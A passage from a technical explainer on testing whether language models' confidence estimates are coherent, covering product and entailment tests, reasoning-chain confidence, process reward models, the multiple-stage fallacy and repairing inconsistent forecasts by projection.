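For the full question and the second step, they used the highest confidence given to any answer in the 16 runs. The second test, based on entailment, counts a violation whenever confidence in the full answer exceeds confidence in the second step with the correct town supplied. The reasoning is that answering both steps cannot be easier than answering one.

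The average gap in the product test was 0.060 for stated confidence, 0.268 for true-token confidence and 0.257 for sampled confidence. Sampled confidence violated the entailment rule on 31% of questions. The lowest rate among the other methods was 4.9%.

### Saturation as a false pass

Stated confidence seems to do best on the product test, but Matta and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since a model that assigns 1.0 to everything has a gap of zero.

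Matta and colleagues exposed the problem with a different check, adding up the model's confidences when it gave several different answers to the same question. The total should be 1, but it was off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for true-token confidence. Six rival answers, each with a confidence near 1, would give a total of about 6. Sampled confidences always add up to 1 because they are shares of the same set of runs, so one learns nothing about the model when they pass this check.

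The next table shows how two uninformative forecasters would do on different checks.

| Check | Always says 1.0 | Always says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction no more probable than its parts | Passes | Passes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Passes | Passes |
| Product rule | Passes | Off by 0.25 |
| Statement and negation add up to 1 | Off by 1 | Passes |
| Three rival answers add up to 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 0.5 |

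A tester who checks only conjunctions can therefore give a perfect score to a model that is certain of everything. Adding rival answers to the test catches both of these forecasters, but not every uninformative one. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negated label, without reading the item.

Saturated confidences can still fail the product test. True-token confidence was also crowded near the extremes, but it had the largest gap. If a model's confidence is close to 1 for the full question and close to 0 for one of the steps, the gap is almost 1. The false pass occurs when the linked confidences are all close to 1.

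A tester can guard against it by reporting how the confidences are distributed and by choosing questions on which the model is unsure. A tester comparing two models can also look at questions where their confidences are similar. Li and colleagues did this for 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen gave nearly the same probability to "the label is X". The average gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first-word probabilities, so Jev's advantage did not come from giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

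### Does the 31% measure incoherence?

Sampled confidence avoids most of the saturation, but the 31% violation rate has other problems, including chance variation. With 16 runs, a model that gives a particular answer 70% of the time can easily give it in 9 runs or in 13. The table shows how often chance alone would make a model violate the entailment rule when its long-run confidences obey it.

| Long-run confidence, full question | Long-run confidence, second step | Chance of an apparent violation |
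|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 7% |

Chance also affects the product test, because noise in the confidences keeps the average absolute gap above zero. If the long-run confidences are 0.8 for each step and exactly 0.64 for the full question, 16 runs of each will give an average gap of about 0.13, half of the reported 0.257.

To address sampling noise, Matta and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with 4, 8 and 16 runs on six models. With more runs, the calibration error fell from 0.436 to 0.339, but the differences between paraphrases of a question grew from 0.438 to 0.508. They conclude that the violations are real properties of the models. This is reasonable evidence for the paraphrase result, since noise should shrink as runs are added, but they report no such check for the product and entailment tests. A tester could settle whether noise explains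 those violations by simulating a coherent model with the same number of runs and comparing its violation rate with the observed one.

Using the highest confidence biases the estimate upward. If a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, each has a long-run confidence of 0.25, but the most frequent answer in 16 runs will have an average share of 0.38. The bias is largest when answers are scattered, which is more likely on the full question than on the easier second step, so the bias tends to create entailment violations.

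A more basic problem is that a wrong belief about the first step can look like incoherence. Suppose the novelist was born in a small Spanish town, but the model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.8 and the correct town only 0.05. It is 0.9 confident about who was mayor of Lisbon, so it names that person with a confidence of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When told the correct town, it names a mayor with a confidence of only 0.3.

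These confidences are coherent. The model is wrong about the town, so being given the correct town should lower its confidence about the mayor. The entailment test still records a violation, because 0.72 is higher than 0.3, and the product test records a gap of 0.72 − 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.7.

Matta and colleagues define a correct answer as one that gets both steps right, but this does not meet the objection, because their experiment measures confidence only in the final answer. A final answer can also be correct without depending on the second step. The model may have memorized a sentence that links the novelist directly to the mayor, or the full question may contain a clue that is missing from the second step.

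A sounder test would follow the model's own first answer and one particular final answer. In the example, the model's confidence that the mayor of Lisbon is the right final answer should satisfy

0.8 × 0.9 ≤ confidence ≤ 0.8 × 0.9 + (1 − 0.8)

Any value from 0.72 to 0.92 is coherent, because the same person could be the right answer even if the novelist was born elsewhere. Unlike the original, this version does not require the tester to know the correct first answer.

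It is also unclear which comparison produced the 31%. The main text says that the entailment test compares the full question with its second step, but the appendix describes a dataset in which each full question has only a first-step version. A language model grouped the answers by meaning. If it put two wordings of the same answer into different groups, the sampled confidence would be too low. Matta and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 94% for this kind of grouping on short factual questions.

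### Results for other models

Matta and colleagues also ran the two tests on five other models, using sampled confidence. They report 200 questions per task for these runs, but the standard errors of the violation rates imply far fewer.

| Model | Average product gap | Entailment violations | Questions implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 | 14% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.244 | 40% | 35 |
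| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.286 | 28% | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.273 | 23% | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.247 | 24% | 38 |

Matta and colleagues excluded answers in which a model refused or ran out of space, which may explain the missing questions. The smallest Llama model's 14% violation rate comes from two violations in 14 questions. The table is too imprecise to show whether larger models are more coherent.

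The same caution applies to their results on preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people or a reward model prefer. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that had received more of this training. Nemotron's product gap was 15% larger, a difference of about 0.04, which could easily be chance if the samples were as small as those in the table.

The training also reduced the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325, but it removed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 59% to 50%, the same as guessing. The abstract's claim that preference training makes confidence more useful is therefore true only of calibration. The baseline figures are identical to those in the appendix for Llama 3.3 70B. If the baseline was that model, the comparison mixes the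 effect of preference training with other differences between versions.

Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced the product gap from 0.244 to 0.144 and the calibration error by 22%, but hardly changed the model's sensitivity to paraphrases. The fall in the product gap is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from one small, old model. A tester would still need to check that the runs had not merely become more uniform, because confidences closer to 1 automatically reduce the gap.

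### Incoherent model or poor reading?

A failed test can mean that the model has no consistent set of probabilities, or that the method of measuring them distorts them. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot directly distinguish between the two. They suggest attributing a failure to the model only if the measurements stay stable when the wording changes. By that standard, the 31% cannot be attributed to the model, because paraphrasing the questions changed the sampled confidence.

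Repeating a question shows how much of a gap is random. Jev's answers to identical questions differed by 0.012 on average, and Li and colleagues estimate that this noise alone would create a gap of 0.013 between a statement and its negation. The actual gap was about five times as large. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent.

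In Li and colleagues' test, "the label is not X" and "the label is Y or Z" mean the same thing, but Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its gap of 0.064 on negation. Some of Jev's apparent error on negation may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording.

The tester can also measure the same model's confidence with a second method. Qwen's first-word probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to less than 1, but its stated probabilities summed to more than 1. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference must come from the method. If both methods had shown a similar gap in the same direction, the model itself would have been the more likely cause.

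Asking all the linked questions in one message tests whether the model can answer coherently when the links between them are visible. GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit fell almost to zero when it gave all 14 probabilities at once, but Jev's gap stayed at 0.064. An improvement does not prove that the model's probabilities were coherent all along, because it may have adjusted them to fit. It also does not help users who ask the questions in separate conversations.

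The remedy for a gap depends on its cause. Averaging repeated answers reduces random noise, and averaging over several wordings reduces sensitivity to phrasing. If only one method of reading the model's confidence fails, the tester can switch to another, unless that one passes because of saturation. A gap that remains after all these changes will also affect anyone who relies on the model's confidences, for example to decide which claims a human should check.

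## Estimating confidence at the end of a reasoning chain

Language models solve many problems by writing out a chain of steps that ends in an answer. A tester can check whether every step is right or whether the final answer is right. A confidence estimate calibrated for one is usually miscalibrated for the other.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in ten steps each, and each step has a 0.95 probability of being right if the steps before it are. All ten steps are then right with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so about 60 of the chains contain no error. The model might still get 85 answers right, because a chain with an error can end in the right answer.

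| | Every step right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 60 | 25 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 15 |

The last step states the answer, so the answer is right if every step is right. The probability of a right answer is therefore the probability that every step is right (here 0.60) plus the probability that the answer is right even though at least one step is wrong (here 0.25), for a total of 0.85.

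A confidence of 0.60 is accurate for the whole chain, but the confidence for the answer alone should be 0.85. The chain's figure matters to someone who wants to publish the argument, and the answer's figure is enough for someone who only wants the result.

A flawed chain can reach the right answer because a later step corrects the mistake, because two mistakes cancel out, or because the wrong step doesn't affect the answer. It can also get there by luck, which is more likely when there are fewer possible answers. If every flawed chain ended in a random guess, a model whose chains are flawless 60% of the time would get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and 70% of questions with four options. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that checking only the final answer can reward wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

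### When multiplying is exact

As with any conjunction, multiplying the step confidences is exact if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. To get conditional confidences, a tester can ask, "Suppose steps 1 to 4 are right. How likely is it that step 5 is right?" If the tester instead asks, "Is the statement in step 5 true?", the confidence is unconditional, and multiplying such confidences can count one mistake several times.

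For example, a model might work out a bill in five steps. It first reads a price from a blurred receipt, with a 0.9 probability of reading it correctly, and then does four simple sums without arithmetic errors. If the price is wrong, all the later totals are wrong too, so each of the five statements has a 0.9 probability of being true. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.59, but the probability that all five statements are true is 0.9. The conditional confidences, each of which assumes the earlier steps are correct, are 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their product is the correct 0.9.

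The product can be too low for other reasons. If errors share a cause, the product of the steps' unconditional confidences understates how often all the steps are right. If the model corrects a bad calculation, the product still includes the low confidence of the abandoned step. A step that the answer does not need, such as a remark about another way to solve the problem, lowers the product without making the answer less reliable.

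Overconfidence in single steps has the opposite effect, making the product too high. The two errors can cancel out on one set of problems, so that the product matches the model's accuracy by accident. The match probably won't hold on longer or shorter chains.

### Comparing the rules on one chain

Suppose a model estimates when a train will arrive. It reads the distance, converts it to kilometres, infers the average speed from an ambiguous sentence, divides, and adds the departure time. Its conditional confidences in these steps are 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99. The table shows how confident the model would be in its final answer under different rules for combining these values, and how that changes if the chain has five more steps, each with a confidence of 0.98.

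| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Running average, with weight 0.4 on each new step | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Learned from past chains | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The learned rule in this example is simple. The tester has found that 30% of past chains with a wrong step still ended in a right answer, so the confidence in the answer is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.30, or about 0.68. A more complex rule could also use the type of question, the length of the chain or the position of the weakest step.

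If the step confidences are accurate, only the product gives the probability that the whole chain is right. The minimum is an upper limit on that probability and is close to the product when one step is much weaker than the rest, but it does not account for the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) argues for using the minimum instead of the sum when training models with step scores, but a rule that works well in training may not give a calibrated probability.

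More seriously, adding five steps that might be wrong raises both averages, even though it can only make an error in the chain more likely. A model could therefore appear more confident just by writing more easy steps. The confidence for the last step is also a poor guide here, because 0.99 is the confidence in adding the departure time, assuming every earlier step was right.

### Process reward models

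The last step's score is the right one to use if each step's score already estimates the probability of a correct final answer. Many *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, produce scores of this kind. Developers use these models mainly to choose between solutions or to train other models.

A process reward model learns from labelled steps. The survey describes two ways to get the labels. People can mark each step as right or wrong, which is expensive. Or a language model can complete the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct final answers becomes the label. The second method is cheaper, but its labels measure how likely that language model is to reach the correct answer from that step. A wrong step can get a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step can get a low label if the rest of the problem is hard.

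Suppose a model solves a certain problem 80% of the time, and the first four steps leave its chances unchanged. An accurate score for eventual success is 0.8 after each of those steps. Multiplying the four scores would give 0.41, which is too low because each score already includes the chance of mistakes in later steps.

A tester can check a model's step-by-step confidence scores for coherence without knowing the right answer. The score after step 3 should equal the average score after step 4, taken over many possible versions of step 4. If the score is 0.9 after step 3 but averages 0.7 after step 4, at least one of them is wrong.

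Early process reward models were poor at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in mathematical solutions, *Stop Summation* lists an average score of 31.5 out of 100 for the early model Math-Shepherd, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports 73.0 for the later Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. But better error detection did not make the scores these models assign reliable as probabilities.

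In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested the same Qwen reward model on solutions by six language models. They completed each partial solution repeatedly and compared the reward model's score with the share of completions that reached the right answer. They then used 500 other problems to retrain the part of the reward model that produces the score. These are the calibration errors for three of the six models on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and on the much harder AIME contests of 2024 and 2025.

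| Model solving the problems | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original scores were mostly too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems. This is unsurprising because the reward model has no information about which model will finish the solution. The most striking improvement, from 0.236 to 0.004, was for Llama 3.2 1B on the AIME problems. That model solved only 0.4% of them, so a forecast of zero for every step would have done about as well.

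Calibration made little difference to choosing the best of several solutions, because only the order of the scores matters for that. It mattered when Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

This gives 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. With the original scores, Llama 3.2 1B made only about one attempt per problem and got 23% of the MATH500 problems right. With the adjusted scores, it made about 41 attempts per problem and got 46% right, close to the 48% it got with a fixed 64 attempts.

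Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error of a score into two parts:

score − P(this model succeeds) = [score − P(labelling model succeeds)] + [P(labelling model succeeds) − P(this model succeeds)]

Suppose a reward model gives a reasoning step a score of 0.80. If the model that produced the training labels would succeed 75% of the time from this step, and the model now solving the problem would succeed 45% of the time, the score is too high by 0.35. Of that, 0.05 comes from the reward model's own error and 0.30 from applying the score to a weaker solver. In tests on problems with images, Qiao and colleagues found that scores were too high for a weak solver, especially on an unfamiliar set of problems. A tester should therefore recalibrate the scores whenever the solver changes.

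*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tests another adjustment and finds that it generally reduces calibration error, except where the original scores were already good. Its MATH500 figures include problems used to fit the adjustment, so its AIME results are the better evidence.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models, which score whether each step is correct, often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One cause is that the training data contain far more right steps than wrong ones, because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake. Some reward models err in the opposite direction. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly classified 91% of correct steps but only 43% of wrong ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B correctly classified 23% of correct steps and 93% of wrong ones.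 Multiplying the step scores would therefore tend to overestimate the chance that a chain is correct with the Qwen model and underestimate it with the Skywork model.

Correcting such a bias may not take much data. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* asked a model whether each step was correct, given the steps before it, and used 100 labelled examples to reduce the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. The paper recommends judging such results by the Brier or log score rather than by calibration error alone. In its tests, one adjustment worked across several subjects but not for computer code.

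### Methods that combine step confidences

Several recent papers propose ways to combine step confidences into one figure. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) multiplies them. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) uses a running average. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a calibrator that uses evidence about the steps. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) adds the uncertainty that each step inherits from earlier ones. The methods predict different things and were tested in different ways.

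| Paper | Event predicted | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | An automatic judge's label matches the human label | Errors caught and cases sent for review |
| Mao and Venkat | The final answer is right | Calibration error and log score |
| Yu and colleagues | The final answer is right | Ranking, calibration error and Brier score |
| Duan and colleagues | The answer is right or the task succeeds | Ranking only |

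None of these methods predicts whether every step is right.

Dang and colleagues evaluated a chatbot that answers questions about 50 Vietnamese news articles. A language model judged 300 answers by comparing each with a reference answer in a few steps of its own choosing, and gave a confidence for each step. If the product of these confidences fell below a threshold, a person reviewed the case. In one case, the chatbot said a treasure included silver coins but left out their number and dates. The judge's step confidences included 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to about 0.1, so the answer went to review. Human annotators also disagreed about it.

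With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five steps, reviewing less than 30% of the cases caught over 90% of GPT-4o mini's wrong labels. A random selection of the same size would catch about 30%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, reviewing around 45% of the cases caught about 60% of the errors, which is not much better than chance.

The stepwise method also seems to have created many of the errors it caught. The published accuracies imply that GPT-4o mini gave about 24 wrong labels when it judged each answer in one go and about 56 when it used up to three steps. Dang and colleagues did not check whether a product of 0.4 means a 40% chance of a correct label, nor did they compare the product with the lowest step confidence or with the overall confidence that the judge also stated. More steps lower the product even when confidence in each step is fairly high, so the filter may partly be selecting long chains.

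Mao and Venkat calculate each step's confidence from the probabilities of its words, leaving out words that have little connection with the previous step. They then update a running figure:

new confidence = δ × confidence in this step + (1 − δ) × previous confidence

The method was tested with Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on Chinese college-entrance mathematics problems and on questions about cause and effect. On the mathematics problems, its calibration error was 3.6% for Qwen and 5.1% for Gemma, compared with 10.1% and 9.5% for the best alternatives. On the cause-and-effect questions, it also had the lowest calibration error for Qwen, but its error for Gemma was 11.0%, slightly worse than another method's 10.1%.

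These results do not show that a running average is the right way to combine steps. Mao and Venkat want to keep early doubts from getting lost, but with δ at 0.4, the first of ten steps has a weight of only 1% in the final figure. The best values of δ were between 0.2 and 0.6, and the paper does not describe separate data for choosing them. It also does not report how many answers were right, so readers cannot tell how much information the confidences contain. For example, Qwen's log score on mathematics was 0.445, but a constant forecast would score about the same if 84% of the answers were right.

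In ChainUQ, a small network uses the internal states of the model that wrote the chain to estimate how likely the chain's conclusion is to be right. A calibrator then adjusts this estimate using evidence about the chain, including a larger model's ratings of whether each step is supported, consistent with earlier steps and useful for the conclusion. In the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chains and Mistral Small 24B rated the steps. The table compares Brier scores with and without the evidence about the steps. Without it, the calibrator is isotonic regression, which adjusts confidences without changing their order.

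| Questions | What marks the answer as right | Brier score, without step evidence | Brier score, with step evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mistral Small | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | Mistral Small | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | Mistral Small | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | Exact match with the answer key | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The evidence about the steps helped greatly on the three datasets where the same judge also marked the answers, but made almost no difference on StrategyQA, where a fixed rule marked them. The judge may have made the same mistakes in both tasks, which would make its step verdicts look more informative than they are. There was also less room for improvement on StrategyQA, since a constant forecast would already score about 0.12. Yu and colleagues report that two larger judges agreed with Mistral Small on over 91% of verdicts, which makes gross errors unlikely but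 does not rule out shared ones.

Even if the verdicts are accurate, part of the gain may come from using a 24-billion-parameter model to check the work of an 8-billion-parameter one. A fair comparison would be to ask the larger model directly whether the answer is right. Yu and colleagues also refitted the calibrator on validation questions from each dataset, so the results do not show that one calibrator works across datasets. On MuSiQue, isotonic regression had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.017 against 0.020, but a much worse Brier score.

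Duan and colleagues study agents, which act in several steps and see the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent that is unsure which folder contains a file may be very sure of its next command once it has picked one. A measure of uncertainty that covers only that command would miss the doubt about the folder. Their method, UProp, therefore adds a term for how much a decision depends on earlier decisions that could have gone differently. It estimates this term by sampling ten complete runs and ten possible decisions at every step.

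On tasks in a Linux operating system, a successful run had on average a 77% chance of getting a lower uncertainty score than a failed one. The chance was 75% with the best alternative, which averaged the uncertainty of the separate steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 63% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. When Duan and colleagues removed the inherited uncertainty from the score, the result on the Linux tasks fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for every model, so including it seems to help.

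UProp's theory starts from the same chain rule as the product, but in logarithms, so the negative log probability of a run is the sum of the negative log conditional probabilities of its steps. Each conditional probability measures how likely the agent is to choose an action, not how likely the action is to be right. An agent that always opens the same wrong folder therefore has no uncertainty of this kind. UProp's final score is not a probability, so a tester would have to use observed success rates to fit a conversion from scores to probabilities before testing calibration.

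Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUT*, extend the idea by sampling several chains, merging steps that mean the same thing, and passing the uncertainty through the resulting graph. They report better results than 45 other methods across four models and five datasets, but they too measured only ranking, which would not change if every confidence were halved.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People often forecast an event that must pass through several stages by multiplying the probabilities of the stages. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, the probability of surviving all six was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome cannot prove that 2% was too low, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, uses the forecast as an example of what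 he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He argues that breaking a claim into many stages tends to make its estimated probability too low.

- People do not take enough account of the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five of them is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, and deserves more than 50% at the sixth.
- People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1. If six stages each have a true probability of 0.95 and a forecaster gives them 0.85, the product is 0.38 instead of 0.74.
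- The event may happen in a way that skips one of the stages.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a well-known staged estimate, gives probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six premises that together imply a catastrophe by 2070. The product is about 5%. Multiplying is correct here because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, and the 95% shows that Carlsmith is willing to give a stage a high probability. He says he cares less about the exact number than about setting out the argument so that people can debate it. Someone who thinks 5% is far too low has to say which premise deserves a higher probability or describe another route to catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

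Yudkowsky's objection concerns the numbers people put into the multiplication rule and the routes they leave out, not the rule itself. Conditional wording alone does not solve the problem, because a forecaster can read "given that the first five stages have happened" and still fail to adjust. A single overall guess is not a neutral standard for judging the product either. People sometimes rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, so their overall guesses can be too high. Splitting a forecast into stages can also push an estimate up. If a forecaster lists everything that must go right to avoid a disaster, reluctance to give those steps high probabilities makes the disaster look too likely.

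A tester can measure whether a language model makes this error. Suppose the tester collects 200 four-stage events, and the model assigns each stage a probability of 0.7 given that the earlier stages have happened. The tester scores each stage only in the cases where the earlier stages did happen.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases in which it happened | Share | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
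| 1 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 140 | 112 | 80% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 112 | 101 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 101 | 96 | 95% | 0.70 |

The model's product is 0.24, but all four stages happen in 48% of cases. Its confidence is accurate at the start and then increasingly too low, as would happen if it adjusted too little for the earlier stages. If the event itself happens in 110 cases, or 55%, the other 7 percentage points come from routes that skip a stage. If the shares had fallen below 70% at the later stages, the model's product would have been too high.

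The tester can also divide the same event into two, four and eight stages. A coherent model's stage probabilities should multiply to the same product each time, provided each set of stages covers the same conditions. If the product falls as the number of stages grows, the division into stages is lowering the estimate. Finally, the tester can ask for the probability of the event directly and compare the Brier scores of the direct and staged estimates. Potash's opposite results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on conjunctions suggest that different models may need different corrections.

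### A recommended procedure

1. Decide whether the confidence is for the whole chain or for the final answer. Label both on a sample of problems, because the difference shows how often flawed reasoning reaches a right answer.
2. Fix a rule for dividing chains into steps before looking at the outcomes. Leave out abandoned calculations and steps that the answer does not need, and add any unstated steps that it does need.
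3. Find out what each step score means. If it is the probability that a step is right given the earlier ones, multiply. If it is the probability of eventual success, use the last score.
4. Correct the step scores using labelled steps from the same model and the same kind of problem.
5. For the final answer, fit a rule that converts the product, or the last score, into the share of right answers. A few simple inputs are safer than many if there are only a few hundred labelled chains.
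6. Test the result on new problems. Compare its Brier score with those of a constant forecast, the minimum step confidence, sampled confidence and the model's direct statement of confidence in its answer. Report short and long chains separately.
7. Repeat the test when the model, the type of problem or the prompt changes.

A tester can see some signs of failure before knowing any outcomes. The final confidence should not rise when the model adds routine steps that could be wrong, and it should not change much when the tester splits one step into two. If either happens, the confidence partly reflects how the reasoning is written.

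Other signs appear when the tester compares confidence with outcomes. If confidence falls with length but accuracy does not, the chains probably contain unneeded or corrected steps, or the tester has multiplied unconditional confidences. If many low-confidence chains end in right answers, the tester may be using confidence in the whole chain as confidence in the answer. A low calibration error with a Brier score no better than that of a constant forecast means the method does not separate good chains from bad ones. If the results get much worse when a different judge marks the answers, the method has probably been fitted to the habits of the original judge.

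## Repairing confidences that contradict one another

When linked confidences contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and, in a separate conversation, 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Raising the first to 0.50 or lowering the second to 0.40 would restore coherence, and the numbers alone give no reason to prefer either change.

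### Projection

*Projection* replaces a set of confidences with the nearest coherent set. "Nearest" usually means the set with the smallest sum of squared changes. In the election example, projection moves both confidences to 0.45.

This lowers the sum of the two squared errors whatever happens in the election.

| Result | Summed squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
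| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Does neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The same is true of any linked set of statements. To prove this, let q be the list of the model's confidences, p the projected list, and v the list of outcomes, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For any lists x and y, let |x|² be the sum of the squares of x's entries, and x·y the sum of the products of matching entries in x and y.

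1. The outcomes v are themselves coherent, since they are the probabilities of someone who knows what happened. Any mixture of two coherent lists is also coherent, so moving from p a fraction t of the way towards v gives another coherent list.
2. Since p is the coherent list nearest to q, this move cannot bring it closer to q. Therefore t²|v − p|² − 2t(q − p)·(v − p) ≥ 0. When t is very small, the first term is negligible, so (q − p)·(v − p) cannot be positive.
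3. It follows that |v − q|² = |v − p|² + |q − p|² − 2(q − p)·(v − p) ≥ |v − p|² + |q − p|².

The summed squared error therefore falls by at least |q − p|², the squared distance between the old and new confidences. In the example, the squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which equals the improvement in the first and last rows of the table.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove more generally that, for any proper score, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a better total score in every possible case, and that no coherent forecast has such an alternative. They credit Bruno de Finetti with starting this line of work, using squared error.

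Each score has its own measure of distance. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the one for the log score. If exactly one of several rival answers is right, repairing the confidences with this distance shifts the log-odds of every answer by the same amount. Suppose a model gives three rival answers 0.90, 0.20 and 0.02, which add up to 1.12. Squared distance changes them to 0.85, 0.15 and 0, whereas the log-score distance changes them to about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. A tester who uses the log score should choose the second repair, because the first would receive an infinite penalty if the third answer were right.

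### Why a single forecast can get worse

The guarantee covers the summed squared error, so projection can still make an individual forecast worse. Suppose the true probabilities in the election example are 0.40 and 0.30. The first forecast was exactly right, and projection makes it wrong by 0.05. But the error in the second forecast falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so the summed squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. If the true probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts would improve.

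Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can needlessly worsen a correct forecast. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the whole set of forecasts rather than any single one. Projection is certain to benefit someone who bets on both margins, but it may not benefit someone who cares only about the 1% margin.

Projection can also imply something that nobody believes. Setting both confidences to 0.45 leaves no chance that the candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, because projection stops at the edge of the coherent range. Asking the model about a margin between 1% and 5% helps, because its confidence in a win by at least 1% should equal the sum of the other two. If the model answers 0.10, projecting that together with the two original confidences gives about 0.467 for at least 1%, 0.433 for at least 5%, and 0.033 for a margin in between.

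If a model gives 0.9 to each of two claims and 0.7 to their conjunction, projecting these confidences onto the nearest coherent values gives about 0.867, 0.867 and 0.733. These values imply that the two claims are never false together, which is rarely plausible. A tester who knows how often such claims are false together would do better to use that information instead.

A mixture of two coherent lists may be incoherent if the lists include conditional probabilities, so the proof above does not apply to such lists. For example, if P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B) are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04 in one list and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64 in another, their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, but coherence requires P(A and B) to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A tester can instead project P(A) and P(A and B), then divide the projected P(A and B) by the projected P(A) to get P(B|A).

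When there are few statements, ordinary optimisation software can find the projection. Dies and colleagues used Dykstra's algorithm, which enforces each constraint in turn and repeats until the values converge.

### Recalibrating each confidence separately

Recalibration can make coherent confidences contradict one another. *Platt scaling*, a common method, adjusts the log-odds of each confidence by a fixed rule. The version that Yuan and colleagues tested multiplies the log-odds by √3, because language models tend to give confidences too close to 0.5. The example below applies this version to three rival answers whose confidences were coherent.

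| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Answer 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.77 |

With only two answers, this version of the method keeps the total at 1 if the two confidences already sum to 1. For example, 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.81 and 0.19. But it can make an existing inconsistency worse. If a model gives 0.60 to a statement and 0.50 to its negation, scaling raises the total from 1.10 to 1.17.

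Any single rule that adjusts each confidence separately will make the confidences in some pair or triple of rival answers stop adding up to 1, unless it leaves every confidence unchanged. A tester should therefore recalibrate before projecting, then check calibration again, because projection can disturb it.

Averaging is safer. If several sets of confidences are each coherent, their plain average is coherent too.

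### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

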